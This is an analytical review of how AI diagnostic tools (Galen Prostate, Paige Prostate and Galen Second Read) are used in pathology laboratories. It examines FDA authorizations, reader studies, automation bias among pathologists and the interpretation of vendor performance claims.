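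Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) have since described an Antwerp hospital laboratory's first year with Galen Prostate, an algorithm from the company Ibex, in *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*. The laboratory used a strong form of preprocessing with visible results. Its information system sent the slides for analysis, and during the primary diagnosis the pathologist saw coloured heat maps of suspicious areas and a partly completed report. After the pathologist had corrected and approved the report, its contents passed automatically into the laboratory's records. This saves typing, but the pathologist starts from the algorithm's answers and has to notice any that are wrong.

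Deman and colleagues compared 528 cases from 2023, before the algorithm was in use, with 526 from 2024. For April to December, the mean number of IHC slides per case fell from 2.89 in 2023 to 2.13 in 2024. They describe the reduction as about a third, although these figures give about a quarter. Over the same months, the mean turnaround time, from assignment of the case to the first validated report, fell by about nine hours, from 2.09 to 1.71 days. In the first quarter it rose by about seven hours, which they attribute partly to learning the new system.

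The staining result is more convincing than the turnaround result. Staining fell by a similar amount in both periods, whereas turnaround had already varied without AI. In 2023 it averaged 1.65 days in the first quarter and 2.09 days in the rest of the year, a larger difference than the later improvement. Deman and colleagues note that more prostate specialists were on site in early 2023. They did not measure whether diagnostic accuracy changed.

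In the largest recent evaluation, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) introduced Paige Prostate in stages at three English NHS hospitals. In the last stage, covering 604 cases, pathologists could see the output from the start and consult it at any time. Between the 564 cases from before the introduction and these 604, the share with an IHC request fell from 39% to 24% at the first hospital, from 26% to 14% at the second and from 40% to 21% at the third. All three reductions remained significant after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses.

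Turnaround time improved less consistently. It fell by an average of 30 hours at the first hospital. It rose by 6 hours at one of the other two and fell by 29 hours at the other, but neither of these changes was statistically significant. The second hospital reports every biopsy twice, in time for a scheduled meeting, so faster reading there would not necessarily produce an earlier report.

The Antwerp and English studies both compare one period with a later one, so other changes in the laboratory may have contributed to their results. Still, IHC use fell in Utrecht, Antwerp and all three English hospitals, with two different prostate algorithms, so visible results probably reduce IHC use in prostate biopsies. The evidence on whether they save time is mixed.

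### The slide without a mark

The main risk of visible results is an omission error on a slide that the algorithm has not marked. Giving such slides a shorter look is reasonable if the algorithm is nearly always right, and would provide much of the time saving. But it can have serious consequences on the few slides where the algorithm is wrong.

Suppose an algorithm misses 4 cancers in 100. A pathologist who searches the unmarked slides thoroughly and overlooks 5% of the cancers there will miss 0.2 of those 4 on average. If the pathologist looks more quickly and overlooks half of them, the number rises to 2. The pathologist may still miss fewer cancers overall than without the algorithm, because the marks help with the other 96, but patients whose cancers the algorithm missed are worse off. These numbers are invented, but experiments have measured the underlying automation bias.

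All eight English pathologists who answered the final survey agreed that in most cases they felt confident that a result with no suspicious areas meant benign tissue. As a group, they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the algorithm's most useful function. Browning and colleagues warn that relying too much on the algorithm could lead pathologists to miss cancers, and advise them to keep examining all the tissue on the slide.

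Their data contain a possible sign of this effect. In an earlier stage at two of the hospitals, pathologists had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the algorithm's output. In 11 of 321 cases from that stage, the algorithm's label was benign but the final reported diagnosis was cancer or atypical (suspicious but not conclusive). When pathologists at the same hospitals could see the same algorithm's output from the start, this happened in only 2 of 392 cases. Seeing a benign label may have made pathologists less willing to call a doubtful focus atypical. Browning and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier stage may have made pathologists unusually careful, so that they overthought some cases, and that chance may also have contributed. Almost all the disputed cases were atypical rather than definite cancers, and without an independent reference diagnosis nobody can tell which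 set of reports was more accurate.

This also makes the algorithm's measured sensitivity hard to interpret when its results are visible. Browning and colleagues calculated it against the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the algorithm's answer. If both miss a cancer, the case counts as a correct benign result. The same problem weakens Deman and colleagues' argument that their pathologists in effect assess every slide both with and without the heat map, so that each case further tests the software. A pathologist who has seen the heat map can no longer give an independent opinion, even though the unmarked tissue is always available. The separate test before the Antwerp launch, in which the algorithm agreed with the established diagnosis in all 20 cases, was too small to reveal an occasional miss.

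The Utrecht lymph-node trial did check negative readings independently, but it offered almost no opportunity to observe this effect for the metastases that matter most. The only micrometastasis without an outline was hidden by cautery damage, and closer attention to the routine slide would not have revealed it. A direct test would compare how long pathologists spend on unmarked slides, and how much of the tissue they view at high magnification, in weeks with and without AI. Utrecht's viewing software already tracks part of this.

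Some systems deliberately limit what the pathologist looks at. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system by Dov and colleagues that selects the 20 most suspicious regions of each prostate biopsy. The pathologist can call a biopsy negative after viewing only those regions, much as some systems for cervical smears present preselected fields. In Dov and colleagues' study, this method had a sensitivity of 99.2% and ruled out about 70% of the benign slides. A pathologist who calls a biopsy negative this way will miss any cancer outside the 20 regions, even if they follow the procedure correctly.

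## Preprocessing with hidden results: Paige Prostate

The Utrecht hospital used Paige Prostate with visible results, but the product's US authorization is for use with hidden results. The FDA authorized the software, made by the New York company Paige, in September 2021 through its route for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices. Paige Prostate was the first AI system for pathology to reach the US market. The FDA later cleared Galen Second Read, which rechecks cases called benign, by comparing it with Paige Prostate.

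Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a page in an online database of FDA decisions, reproduces the agency's summary of the workflow. The software analyses each slide in the background as soon as it is scanned. The pathologist opens the case, reviews the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" (to get more information, such as an extra stain or a colleague's opinion). They activate the tool only after making this decision. If the software has classified the slide as suspicious, the viewer marks the single spot most likely to be cancer. Otherwise, it displays a message that the slide is not suspicious and shows no location.

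If the pathologist has already found cancer, they need do nothing more. If they chose "no cancer" or "defer" and the algorithm finds the slide suspicious, the software prompts them to re-examine it, starting at the mark. They can then change "no cancer" to "defer" or "cancer", or "defer" to "cancer". The workflow is meant to catch missed cancers and has no step for a pathologist who has called cancer on a slide that the algorithm considers benign. The authorized version does not grade or measure tumours.

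### What hiding the result protects, and what it costs

The pathologist examines the whole slide before learning whether the algorithm marked it, so the algorithm's mistakes cannot affect that search. This removes the main danger of visible results, which is that pathologists may spend less time on unmarked slides.

Hiding the result at first does not protect against negative consultations once the mark appears. But if someone recorded the pathologist's first diagnosis, the laboratory can at least see whether the algorithm changed it.

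This design adds time because the marks cannot shorten the search, and the pathologist has to activate the tool and check the result on every slide. An earlier study gives an idea of the time saving lost with this design. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* (2021), a briefing from the body that assesses health technology for England, describes a test of a prototype in which pathologists read slides unaided and then read them again with the tool four weeks later. Average reading time fell from 63 to 55 seconds per slide, which would save about a minute and a half on a twelve-slide biopsy. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%.

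### The study behind the authorization

Sixteen pathologists, two of them specialists in urological pathology, read 527 slides, each from a different patient, of which 171 showed cancer and 356 were benign. They read each slide unaided and recorded an answer they could not later change, then immediately reread the slide with the algorithm's output. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment on all 610 original slides, including 83 that the FDA analysis left out because some patients had contributed more than one.

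Raciti and colleagues write that they deliberately omitted a washout period between readings, to test the product as a second-read device. The study therefore tested preprocessing with hidden results. In the prototype study, the readings were four weeks apart, so the assisted one was a fresh reading, presumably with the output available from the start, which is closer to a test of visible results. The later study did not measure how well pathologists perform when they see the output on opening the case.

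Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity did not change significantly (88.4% to 89.5%), and the FDA announced that the tool had "no impact on the read of benign slide images". The gain in sensitivity varied widely among pathologists. One generalist improved from 73.1% to 97.1% and another from 74.9% to 94.2%, while the other fourteen pathologists gained 5.3 points on average. The two specialists gained 0.6 and 5.3 points.

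These figures count "defer" as a positive answer, which makes it correct on a cancer slide and wrong on a benign one. The summary on Innolitics also gives the number of slides on which the average pathologist changed their answer:

| Change after seeing the output | Cancer slides (of 171) | Benign slides (of 356) |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer to cancer | 2.75 | 0.81 |
| No cancer to defer | 10.56 | 5.19 |
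| Defer to cancer | 5.75 | 1.12 |
| Cancer to defer | 0.44 | 3.19 |
| Defer to no cancer | 0.50 | 9.06 |
| Cancer to no cancer | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement on cancer slides came from pathologists changing their answer from "no cancer" to "defer". The share of cancer slides they called cancer outright rose only from 75.6% to 80.2%. Giving credit for a deferral is reasonable, since an extra stain or a second opinion would usually settle the diagnosis.

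The lack of effect on benign slides is the net result of changes in opposite directions. On average, a pathologist withdrew a false suspicion on almost ten benign slides and formed a new one on six. The authorized workflow has no step for withdrawing a suspicion. If the pathologists had only changed readings from benign to suspicious, the same data would give a specificity of 86.8% and a sensitivity of 97.3%. A laboratory that follows the workflow literally should therefore expect somewhat more false alarms than in the study's headline results.

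A second look alone might have corrected some errors, and no group read the slides twice without the algorithm. Raciti and colleagues respond that the algorithm was right on all 341 readings that changed from wrong to correct or deferred. This is fairly convincing, because the algorithm was wrong on 27 of the 610 slides, and about 15 of the 341 changes should have fallen on those slides if the changes were unrelated to its output.

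It is harder to rule out that the first readings were worse than usual. The pathologists knew they would have the AI's help moments later, and they had a week to read 610 slides twice, without extra stains or clinical details. Paige funded the study and employed most of its authors.

### The algorithm on its own

The FDA summary gives the algorithm's own sensitivity as 94.5% and its specificity as 94.0%. This sensitivity is not comparable with the 96.8% for assisted pathologists, so the two figures do not show whether the combination detects more cancers than the algorithm alone. The algorithm was tested on a different set of 728 slides and by a stricter standard, which counted a cancer slide as missed if the mark was in the wrong place. Misplaced marks accounted for 8 of the 17 misses.

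Raciti and colleagues found a sensitivity of 97.4% for the algorithm alone and 96.6% for the assisted pathologists on the 610 slides of the reader study. The algorithm missed 5 of the 190 cancer or atypical slides, and the average assisted pathologist missed between 6 and 7. The average pathologist must therefore have dismissed at least one or two correct alerts, even with a mark on the slide.

According to Innolitics, the algorithm's specificity was also higher on slides from the hospital that had supplied the training data (96.7%) than on slides from 217 other sites (91.9%). The FDA summary attributes the false alarms to blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts. A laboratory whose slides differ from the training material may therefore get more false alarms.

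### Small tumours and changes for the worse

About half the cancers in the study measured 0.5 mm or less. Raciti and colleagues report that sensitivity improved for all tumour sizes and grades, but their main text gives no figures by size, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the smallest tumours. In one of their examples, a high-grade cancer occupied 2% of the tissue. Twelve of the sixteen pathologists called the slide benign and one deferred. After seeing the mark, nine of these thirteen called it cancer and four deferred.

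Small tumour size does not explain every correction. One pathologist called a slide benign although cancer filled 95% of the tissue, then changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. A pathologist would not overlook a tumour that large, so the error was either a misjudgement or a slip in data entry.

While 341 readings improved, 54 changed from correct or deferred to wrong. In 15 of these, the pathologist first correctly called the slide benign, then changed the diagnosis to cancer. The algorithm had wrongly flagged the slide in 12 of the 15, and these are the study's clearest negative consultations. The most common causes included small groups of small glands that resembled an atypical focus, and a benign gland wrapped around a nerve. In another four readings, a pathologist changed a correct "cancer" to "no cancer" although the algorithm had correctly flagged the slide. Raciti and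 colleagues suspect typing errors, but on one of these slides the algorithm's mark was in the wrong place. A pathologist who looks only at a misplaced mark and finds benign glands there may feel reassured about the whole slide.

False alarms more often led pathologists to defer a diagnosis than to make a wrong one. A further 114 readings changed from correct to deferred, and Raciti and colleagues attribute 112 of them to the algorithm. In practice, many of these deferrals would lead to an unnecessary stain. But 288 deferred readings became correct diagnoses. Over the whole FDA set, the average pathologist deferred slightly more slides with the algorithm's output (59.6) than without it (56.7). The study therefore gives no reason to expect the large fall in staining that Utrecht and the English hospitals saw with visible results. However, the many tiny cancers in the set pushed deferrals up,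 and on benign slides alone deferrals fell slightly.

### From slides to patients

The FDA warned that the benefit per patient would probably be "substantially lower than 7.3%", for two reasons. The study did not allow extra stains, which catch some of the same cancers. Patients also have many biopsies, and cancer is often present in several.

Suppose a pathologist misses 10.5% of cancerous slides, as in the unaided readings, and a patient has cancer on three slides. If the misses were independent, the pathologist would overlook all three in only about 0.1% of such patients (0.105 × 0.105 × 0.105). The tool can therefore do little to help detect whether these patients have cancer at all, although finding an extra positive core may still affect treatment. The patients who stand to gain most have a single small focus on one slide, and they are rarer in practice than in a set that the researchers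 deliberately filled with tiny tumours.

False alarms accumulate across a patient's slides. With a specificity of 94% per slide and independent errors, a benign case with twelve slides would have only a 48% chance of receiving no flags (0.94^12). In reality, the errors cluster in certain patients. NICE summarises a Brazilian study of 100 patients in which the algorithm's specificity was 93% per biopsy but 78% per patient. The algorithm still had a benefit at patient level in that study, as four patients' diagnoses changed from benign to malignant after its results prompted a review.

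### Hidden results in two English hospitals

Browning and colleagues provide the best recent evidence from routine work. In the hidden-results stage of their study, pathologists at two hospitals completed each case, including any stains and second opinions, and locked their report in a study database before they opened the algorithm's output. After seeing the output, they changed 21 of 386 reports. Nineteen of the changes concerned only the grade, which the version authorized in the United States does not assess. In the other two cases, they changed a benign diagnosis, one to a small low-grade cancer and the other to an atypical focus. Panels of pathologists and treating doctors judged that 5 of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care.

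The tool thus added 2 detections to the 321 cases finally reported as cancer or atypical, or 0.6%. This agrees with the FDA's warning, although it is a different measure from the 7.3 points per slide. The pathologists were all specialists, so general departments might gain more. The study also would not have revealed a cancer that both the pathologist and the algorithm missed.

One of the two detections is debatable. The pathologist had seen the tiny focus of cancer, thought it was probably benign and was considering IHC, but expected the algorithm to flag it and so support a request for the stain. Without the algorithm, the pathologist would have ordered the stain anyway. The algorithm's result can therefore influence the first reading even while it is hidden, because the pathologist knows it is coming.

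The procedure also took a lot of work. The algorithm flagged at least one slide in 22 of the 65 cases finally reported as benign or precancerous. The study's rules required a further stain or opinion for most disagreements about diagnosis or grade, and 142 cases needed one, about seven for every report that changed. The third hospital abandoned the stage after 11 cases because data entry and the compulsory reviews took too long. Much of the extra work came from the study's rules, so a simpler procedure with hidden results might still be practical.

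### Does anything enforce the first reading?

Outside the United States, pathologists can see more of the output and see it earlier. The trial registry entry for the English study, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists coloured overlays and figures for the grade, length and quantity of tumour. An additional module can fade out benign tissue so that only suspicious areas stand out. NICE described a viewer in which pathologists could look at the tissue and the results at the same time. Both the Utrecht trial by Flach and colleagues and the last stage of the English study used visible results, so the most recent evidence on the product in routine use comes largely from a different design than the one the FDA authorized.

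Even under the American workflow, little prevents a pathologist from looking at the result early. The pathologist must activate the tool, so the result will not appear by accident, but the ten steps in the FDA's description include no lock on the output until a diagnosis is recorded. The locks in the reader study and in the English hospitals were part of the researchers' data-collection procedures. A hurried pathologist could presumably activate the tool on opening the slide, contrary to the instructions, and have the result visible from the start.

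There is a good case for building the lock into routine software. The pathologist would choose "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" before seeing the algorithm's result, in the same session and without the detailed forms that the third English hospital could not manage. The laboratory would then have the pathologist's first diagnosis, the algorithm's result and the final diagnosis for every slide. It could count how often the algorithm corrected or caused an error, which is impossible if the pathologist sees the result from the start. It would still need an independent check, such as IHC on a sample of negative cases, to find cancers that both the pathologist and the algorithm had missed.

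Locking the algorithm's result until pathologists record an answer doesn't ensure that they search the slide carefully. Those who expect the algorithm to catch their mistakes may glance at a slide, click "no cancer" and wait for the mark, which would make the algorithm look more useful in the record than it is. Viewing records like Utrecht's could reveal this habit. A laboratory could limit the extra work by enforcing the first reading only for a trial period. Browning and colleagues suggest that such a staged introduction could help pathologists validate the tool for themselves and decide how long they need the hidden stage.

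## AI as second reader of benign cases: Galen Second Read

Pathologists who use Paige Prostate as the FDA authorized it have to activate the tool on every slide. With Galen Second Read, they diagnose each case without help, and the software then checks only those they called benign. If it finds nothing suspicious, they have no more work to do.

The software comes from Ibex Medical Analytics. The Antwerp laboratory used the company's Galen Prostate with visible results. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency received the application in May 2024 and cleared the product on 24 January 2025. Ibex now markets it as Ibex Prostate Detect.

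### The cleared workflow

The FDA (2025) describes the workflow in a summary attached to its clearance letter. The pathologist first reads the biopsy as usual. If they diagnose cancer, the software is not used. If they call the case benign, the laboratory sends all the slides from that case to a cloud service, which analyses them in the background. The software measures how much tissue each image contains and how much of it is blurred, and scores the slide for cancer only if both measurements fall within set limits. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the software flags the slide and the case.

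The pathologist can then open each flagged slide and see its score and a heatmap that runs from blue, where cancer is less likely, to red, where it is most likely. They can fade the colours or switch them off to examine the tissue underneath. Slides below the threshold get no heatmap. After looking again, the pathologist can change the diagnosis to cancer, leave it as it was, or get more information, for example from an additional stain.

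The software checks only benign cases, so it cannot catch cancer missed in a case already diagnosed as cancer. If a patient has cancer in two cores and the pathologist finds it in only one, nobody uploads the case, and the software never checks the second core.

The FDA leaves some decisions to the laboratory. It refers both to further review "by a pathologist" and to "a second pathologist review", so presumably either the original pathologist or a colleague could examine the flagged slides. It does not specify whether the report must wait for the result. It rules out using the software to exclude cancer, so expecting an automatic check does not justify reading a case less thoroughly.

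American laboratories also use Ibex's software in ways that the clearance does not cover. According to Ibex Medical Analytics' *Ibex Expands U.S. Footprint with HNL Lab Medicine Partnership*, a Pennsylvania laboratory company is introducing Ibex Prostate, a broader product that also grades cancer, as part of a laboratory-developed test that the FDA has not cleared. CorePlus and Ibex Medical Analytics' *CorePlus and Ibex Expand Partnership with Clinical Deployment of AI-Powered Diagnostics* describes a Puerto Rican laboratory using a related product in its primary diagnostic workflow.

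### A check that works in one direction

The software never receives a case that the pathologist has called cancer, so it cannot lead them to withdraw that diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. It can only turn benign diagnoses into suspicious or malignant ones. Some of these changes will be correct and others will not. Two formulas describe the effect:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (1 − old sensitivity) × share of missed cancers recovered

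new specificity = old specificity × (1 − share of correct benign diagnoses overturned)

Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise.

Reviewing only benign cases protects patients whose cancer the pathologist has found. With visible results, a wrong benign label might lead a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis of cancer, but a second reader of benign cases cannot have this effect. The disadvantage is that false diagnoses of cancer also go uncorrected. In the Paige Prostate reader study, by contrast, pathologists withdrew many false suspicions after seeing the algorithm's output.

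The guarantee also assumes that pathologists who expect a check still read as carefully as they did without the software.

### The algorithm on 347 cases called benign

The first of two studies that Ibex submitted to the FDA tested the algorithm alone, without a pathologist responding to its flags. It covered 347 prostate cases that pathologists at three sites, two of them in the United States, had diagnosed as benign. Two expert pathologists independently determined the correct diagnosis for each slide they reviewed, and a third settled any disagreements. They counted as positive both cancer and atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a suspicious but inconclusive group of small glands.

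| Algorithm's performance | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity by case | 80.8% | 74.1% to 87.6% |
| Specificity by case | 46.9% | 39.5% to 54.3% |
| Sensitivity by slide | 81.0% | 69.2% to 92.9% |
| Specificity by slide | 91.6% | 90.9% to 92.3% |

The FDA adds that the algorithm was more sensitive than the original diagnoses, which had a sensitivity of 0%. That comparison is uninformative because the study included only cases that pathologists had called benign.

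Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* (2025), a database copy of the FDA's longer decision summary, explains how the researchers made these estimates. The algorithm flagged 573 of 5,942 slides, in 202 cases. The experts reviewed all the flagged slides and confirmed cancer or ASAP in 46 cases. To find what the algorithm had missed, they also reviewed every slide from random samples of the remaining cases. They sampled 46 of the 156 flagged cases in which they had not confirmed cancer or ASAP, and found two with cancer or ASAP on an unflagged slide. They also sampled 71 of the 145 unflagged cases and found another two with cancer or ASAP.

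Scaling these four discoveries up to all 347 cases gives about 11 misses, and 46 out of 57 gives the sensitivity of about 81%. The estimate is rather fragile, since one more miss in the sample of flagged cases would have lowered it to about 76%. It may also be slightly too low, because a pathologist who reopens a case for a false flag on one slide might notice cancer on another.

The algorithm's specificity was 46.9%, so it flagged more than half the cases that really were benign. For every 100 cases its pathologists had called benign, a laboratory would have had to reopen 58 and review 165 flagged slides, and would have confirmed cancer or ASAP in 13 cases.

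The extra work is smaller than the number of cases suggests. Reopened cases averaged about three flagged slides, and the heatmap shows the pathologist where to look. Flagged slides made up about a tenth of all slides. However, the FDA's summaries contain no reading times, so they do not show how much of a pathologist's day the reviews would take.

The number of slides per case probably explains much of the low specificity, since each extra slide is another chance of a false alarm. Cases averaged 17 slides overall, but about 37 at one site and about nine at the other two. A laboratory that usually has nine slides per case might therefore reopen fewer cases, although the published results do not give specificity by site.

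Some false alarms also depend on the scan. In a separate test, researchers scanned 38 benign slides three times each on the same scanner. The algorithm wrongly flagged five slides on the first scan, three on the second and five on the third.

### What the 13% refers to

Ibex Medical Analytics claimed in its announcement that the system had found a "13% rate of missed cancers" among consecutive patients first diagnosed as benign. This figure is evidently the 46 confirmed cases divided by all 347 cases in the first study (13.3%). Because the 347 cases exclude patients whose cancer the pathologist found, the figure is not the share of cancers that pathologists miss.

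CAP Today (2025), a pathology magazine, repeated the claim with the correct denominator. Clarke (2025), in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*, incorrectly reported that pathologists without AI had missed 13% of the cancers the AI identified. They had missed all of them, because the study included only cases they had not called cancer.

The share of cancers the pathologists missed also depends on how many they found. Suppose they diagnose cancer in 40 of 100 patients and call the other 60 benign. If 13% of those 60 have cancer, the pathologists have missed about 8 of 48 cancers, or a sixth. If they had diagnosed cancer in only 20 patients, the same 13% would mean they had missed about a third of the cancers.

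The numerator is also broader than the claim implies. It includes ASAP, which is not a diagnosis of cancer, and the published results do not separate it from cancer. They also do not give the grades or sizes of the missed tumours, so it is unclear how many of the 46 patients would have needed treatment. However, the 13% leaves out the cases that the algorithm also missed. Including them raises the estimated share of positive cases to 16.4%.

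Other laboratories may find much less than the 13% in the Ibex study. In the hidden-results stage of the English Paige Prostate study, specialists who could first order extra stains changed only 2 of 67 benign diagnoses (3%). A change counted only if those specialists accepted it themselves, whereas in the Ibex study, experts who had not made the original diagnosis decided whether a flag was correct. The original pathologist might therefore not accept every flag counted in the 13%.

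The announcement also reports a positive predictive value of 99.6% for the heatmap. According to the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, this is the average share of the heatmap's reddest area that was cancer, measured on 27 slides. That area covered only a quarter of the cancer on average. Over the whole coloured area, the predictive value was 31%. A reader could easily mistake the 99.6% for the share of flags that were correct, but in the 347-case study, 14% of flagged slides and 23% of flagged cases were positive.

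### Twelve pathologists and 772 slides

The second study tested how pathologists responded to the flags. Three laboratories in the United States and one elsewhere contributed 772 slides, each from a different patient. Of these, 396 were positive and 376 were benign. At each laboratory, three pathologists read all the slides from that laboratory. Ten of the twelve pathologists were generalists and two specialized in urological pathology.

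The researchers included many difficult slides, and about a quarter of the positive ones had a focus no larger than 0.5 mm. The pathologists saw only the routine stain and had to call each slide positive or benign, although they could note that they would have wanted IHC or a second opinion. Each pathologist read the slides twice, once without the software and once with it, with a two-week washout in between. In the reading with the software, they read each slide unaided and then reviewed any flag. They read half the slides first without the software and the other half first with it.

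| | Without Galen Second Read | With Galen Second Read | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 90.5% (88.5 to 92.6) | 93.9% (92.2 to 95.8) | +3.5 (2.3 to 4.5) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 91.1% (89.3 to 93.2) | 87.9% (85.8 to 90.4) | −3.2 (−4.3 to −1.9) |

Both changes were statistically significant. The pathologists made 1,187 readings of positive slides and called 113 of them (9.5%) benign without the software. With it, they recovered 41 of these 113, or 36.3% (95% confidence interval 28.0% to 45.5%). Those 41 are 3.5% of all 1,187 readings, which matches the FDA's figure of 3.5 percentage points.

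On benign slides, they overturned 36 of 1,027 correct readings, also 3.5%. Another 100 readings were false positives from the start, and the software corrected none of them.

Gains and losses were nearly equal because the set contained so many cancers. About 10% of the readings first called benign were of positive slides, compared with 1.7% of the slides in the first study. If pathologists corrected missed positives and overturned correct benign readings at the same rates on slides like those in the first study, they would wrongly suspect cancer on five or six benign slides for each positive slide they recovered. Most of these suspicions would probably lead to extra stains before anyone reported cancer, and the FDA regards such stains as a way to manage the loss of specificity.

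Oddly, none of the 1,174 readings that were positive without the software became benign with it. If the figures came from separate readings two weeks apart, at least a few pathologists would surely have changed their minds about a doubtful slide. Presumably the analysis either compared first and final answers from the same session or counted every reading that was positive without the software as positive with it.

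Both methods would fit the cleared workflow, but they build the one-way property into the results. The study therefore cannot show whether pathologists read less carefully when they expect a check. At a recovery rate of 36.3%, the gain in sensitivity would disappear if less careful reading raised their initial misses from 9.5% to about 15%.

### Missed by the algorithm or rejected by the pathologist

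The pathologists did not correct the other 72 readings in which they had called a positive slide benign. In each, either the algorithm failed to flag the slide or the pathologist rejected a correct flag. A better algorithm would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. The FDA's tables do not show which of the 72 readings involved a flag, so the number due to each cause can only be estimated.

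The first study's sensitivity is a starting point for estimating how many flags pathologists rejected, because its slides also came from cases that pathologists had called benign. At that slide-level sensitivity of 81.0%, the algorithm would have flagged the slide in about 92 of the 113 missed readings and failed to flag it in about 21. Pathologists accepted 41 of the flags, so they would have rejected about 50. Across the confidence interval for the sensitivity, the number of rejected flags would range from 37 to 64. It could be lower still if the second study's many tiny tumours were harder for the algorithm to detect.

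The differences between pathologists also suggest that they rejected many correct flags.

| Site | Pathologist | Missed positive slides recovered | Correct benign readings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 90 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 75 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 90 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 83 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 85 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 of 17 | 0 of 93 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 of 13 | 8 of 89 |
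| 3 | 8 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 82 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 89 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 80 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 85 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 86 |

Each of the three pathologists at the third site missed 13 positive slides, but one recovered ten of them, another five and the third only one. They read the same set of slides, although they did not necessarily miss the same 13. The algorithm is unlikely to have flagged most of one pathologist's misses and almost none of a colleague's. The difference was just as large at the fourth site, where one pathologist recovered eight of nine missed slides and another recovered one of nine.

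The pathologists who recovered the most also made the most new errors. Pathologists 7 and 12 account for 18 of the 41 recoveries and 19 of the 36 overturned benign readings. Much of the variation may therefore reflect how willing pathologists are to follow a flag more than how well they distinguish correct flags from false ones. Pathologist 6 is an exception, with six recoveries and no new false positives. The confidence interval around the 36.3% is probably too narrow, because its method treats all 113 readings as independent even though the result depends heavily on a few pathologists.

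A rough calculation suggests that the pathologists had trouble telling correct flags from false ones. At the first study's false-alarm rate of 8.4% per slide, the algorithm would have flagged about 86 of the 1,027 correct benign readings, and the pathologists would have followed about 42% of these false flags, compared with 45% of the correct ones. The false-alarm rate was higher in the repeated-scanning tests, at 11 to 14% of readings of benign slides, and at those rates the pathologists would have followed only 25 to 31% of the false flags. Their judgement would still have been far from reliable on these slides, which is not surprising because the correct flags concerned cancers they had just called benign.

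A pathologist could reject a correct flag without being careless. The experts who set the reference diagnosis could use IHC where it was available, while the pathologists in the study had only the routine stain. The slides were hard enough that 32 of the 396 positive ones had originally been reported as benign. A pathologist may look at the right glands, be unable to tell whether they are cancer, and keep their first answer.

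In routine work, the same pathologist could order a stain, so the recovery rate might well be higher than 36.3%. It could also be lower, because pathologists may dismiss flags more quickly after many false alarms. About half the slides in the study were positive, whereas 86% of the flagged slides in the first study were benign.

A laboratory could wrongly reject fewer flags by requiring IHC on every flagged slide. At the €50 per stain reported from the Utrecht prostate trial, this would cost about €8,250 for every 100 cases called benign, or more than €600 for each of the 13 confirmed findings. Asking a colleague to review the flagged slides instead would avoid most of the staining and bring in someone who had not already called the case benign. The second study did not test this, because the same pathologist made the original diagnosis and judged the flag.

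## Second reading in routine laboratories

Routine work consists mostly of slides on which the pathologist has missed nothing, unlike the cancer-rich set in Galen Second Read's reader study. Laboratories in Israel and South Korea have published figures from routine work. The figures are several years old, and people who built or sold the software helped produce them, so they are early evidence.

### Prostate and breast biopsies at Maccabi

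The central laboratory of Maccabi Healthcare Services, Israel's second-largest health provider, handles about 120,000 surgical pathology cases a year. It used Ibex's prostate algorithm as a second reader, and Pantanowitz and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020. Ibex sponsored the study, according to HealthExec's *Prostate algorithm may be ready for routine clinical practice*.

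CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2021) reports that the deployed algorithm analysed 11,429 slides from 941 cases and raised 560 cancer alerts, or 49 per thousand slides. It raised another 90 alerts for a Gleason score of 7 to 10, which indicates a more aggressive tumour. Pathologists ordered further sections or stains after 51 of the cancer alerts (9%) and asked for a third opinion on two of those.

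The summary does not include the number of missed cancers. Laifenfeld described one in an early conference poster, a low-grade cancer that a pathologist at Maccabi had called benign. If that was the only one among the 11,429 slides, the yield was 0.09 missed cancers per thousand slides, and pathologists dealt with 560 alerts to find it. If all 51 orders for further sections or stains confirmed a missed cancer, the yield would be 4.5 per thousand slides, with 11 alerts per cancer. Both rates are per slide, and several slides may come from one patient.

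*Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of a breast algorithm that the same laboratory introduced in December 2019. Several of the researchers worked for Ibex. The algorithm is designed to detect invasive cancer and two earlier conditions, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH). In DCIS, the cancer cells have not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. ADH is an abnormal growth of duct cells that raises the risk of later cancer.

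The laboratory set the alert threshold so that the software would flag roughly the most suspicious 5% of the relevant slides. Between March 2020 and June 2021 it processed 12,031 slides from 5,954 cases.

| Algorithm's suspicion | Pathologist's diagnosis | Slides flagged | Share of slides with that diagnosis | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | Benign | 363 | 4.2% | 272 |
| Invasive cancer | DCIS or ADH | 136 | 15.1% | 81 |
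| DCIS or ADH | Benign | 333 | 3.8% | 237 |

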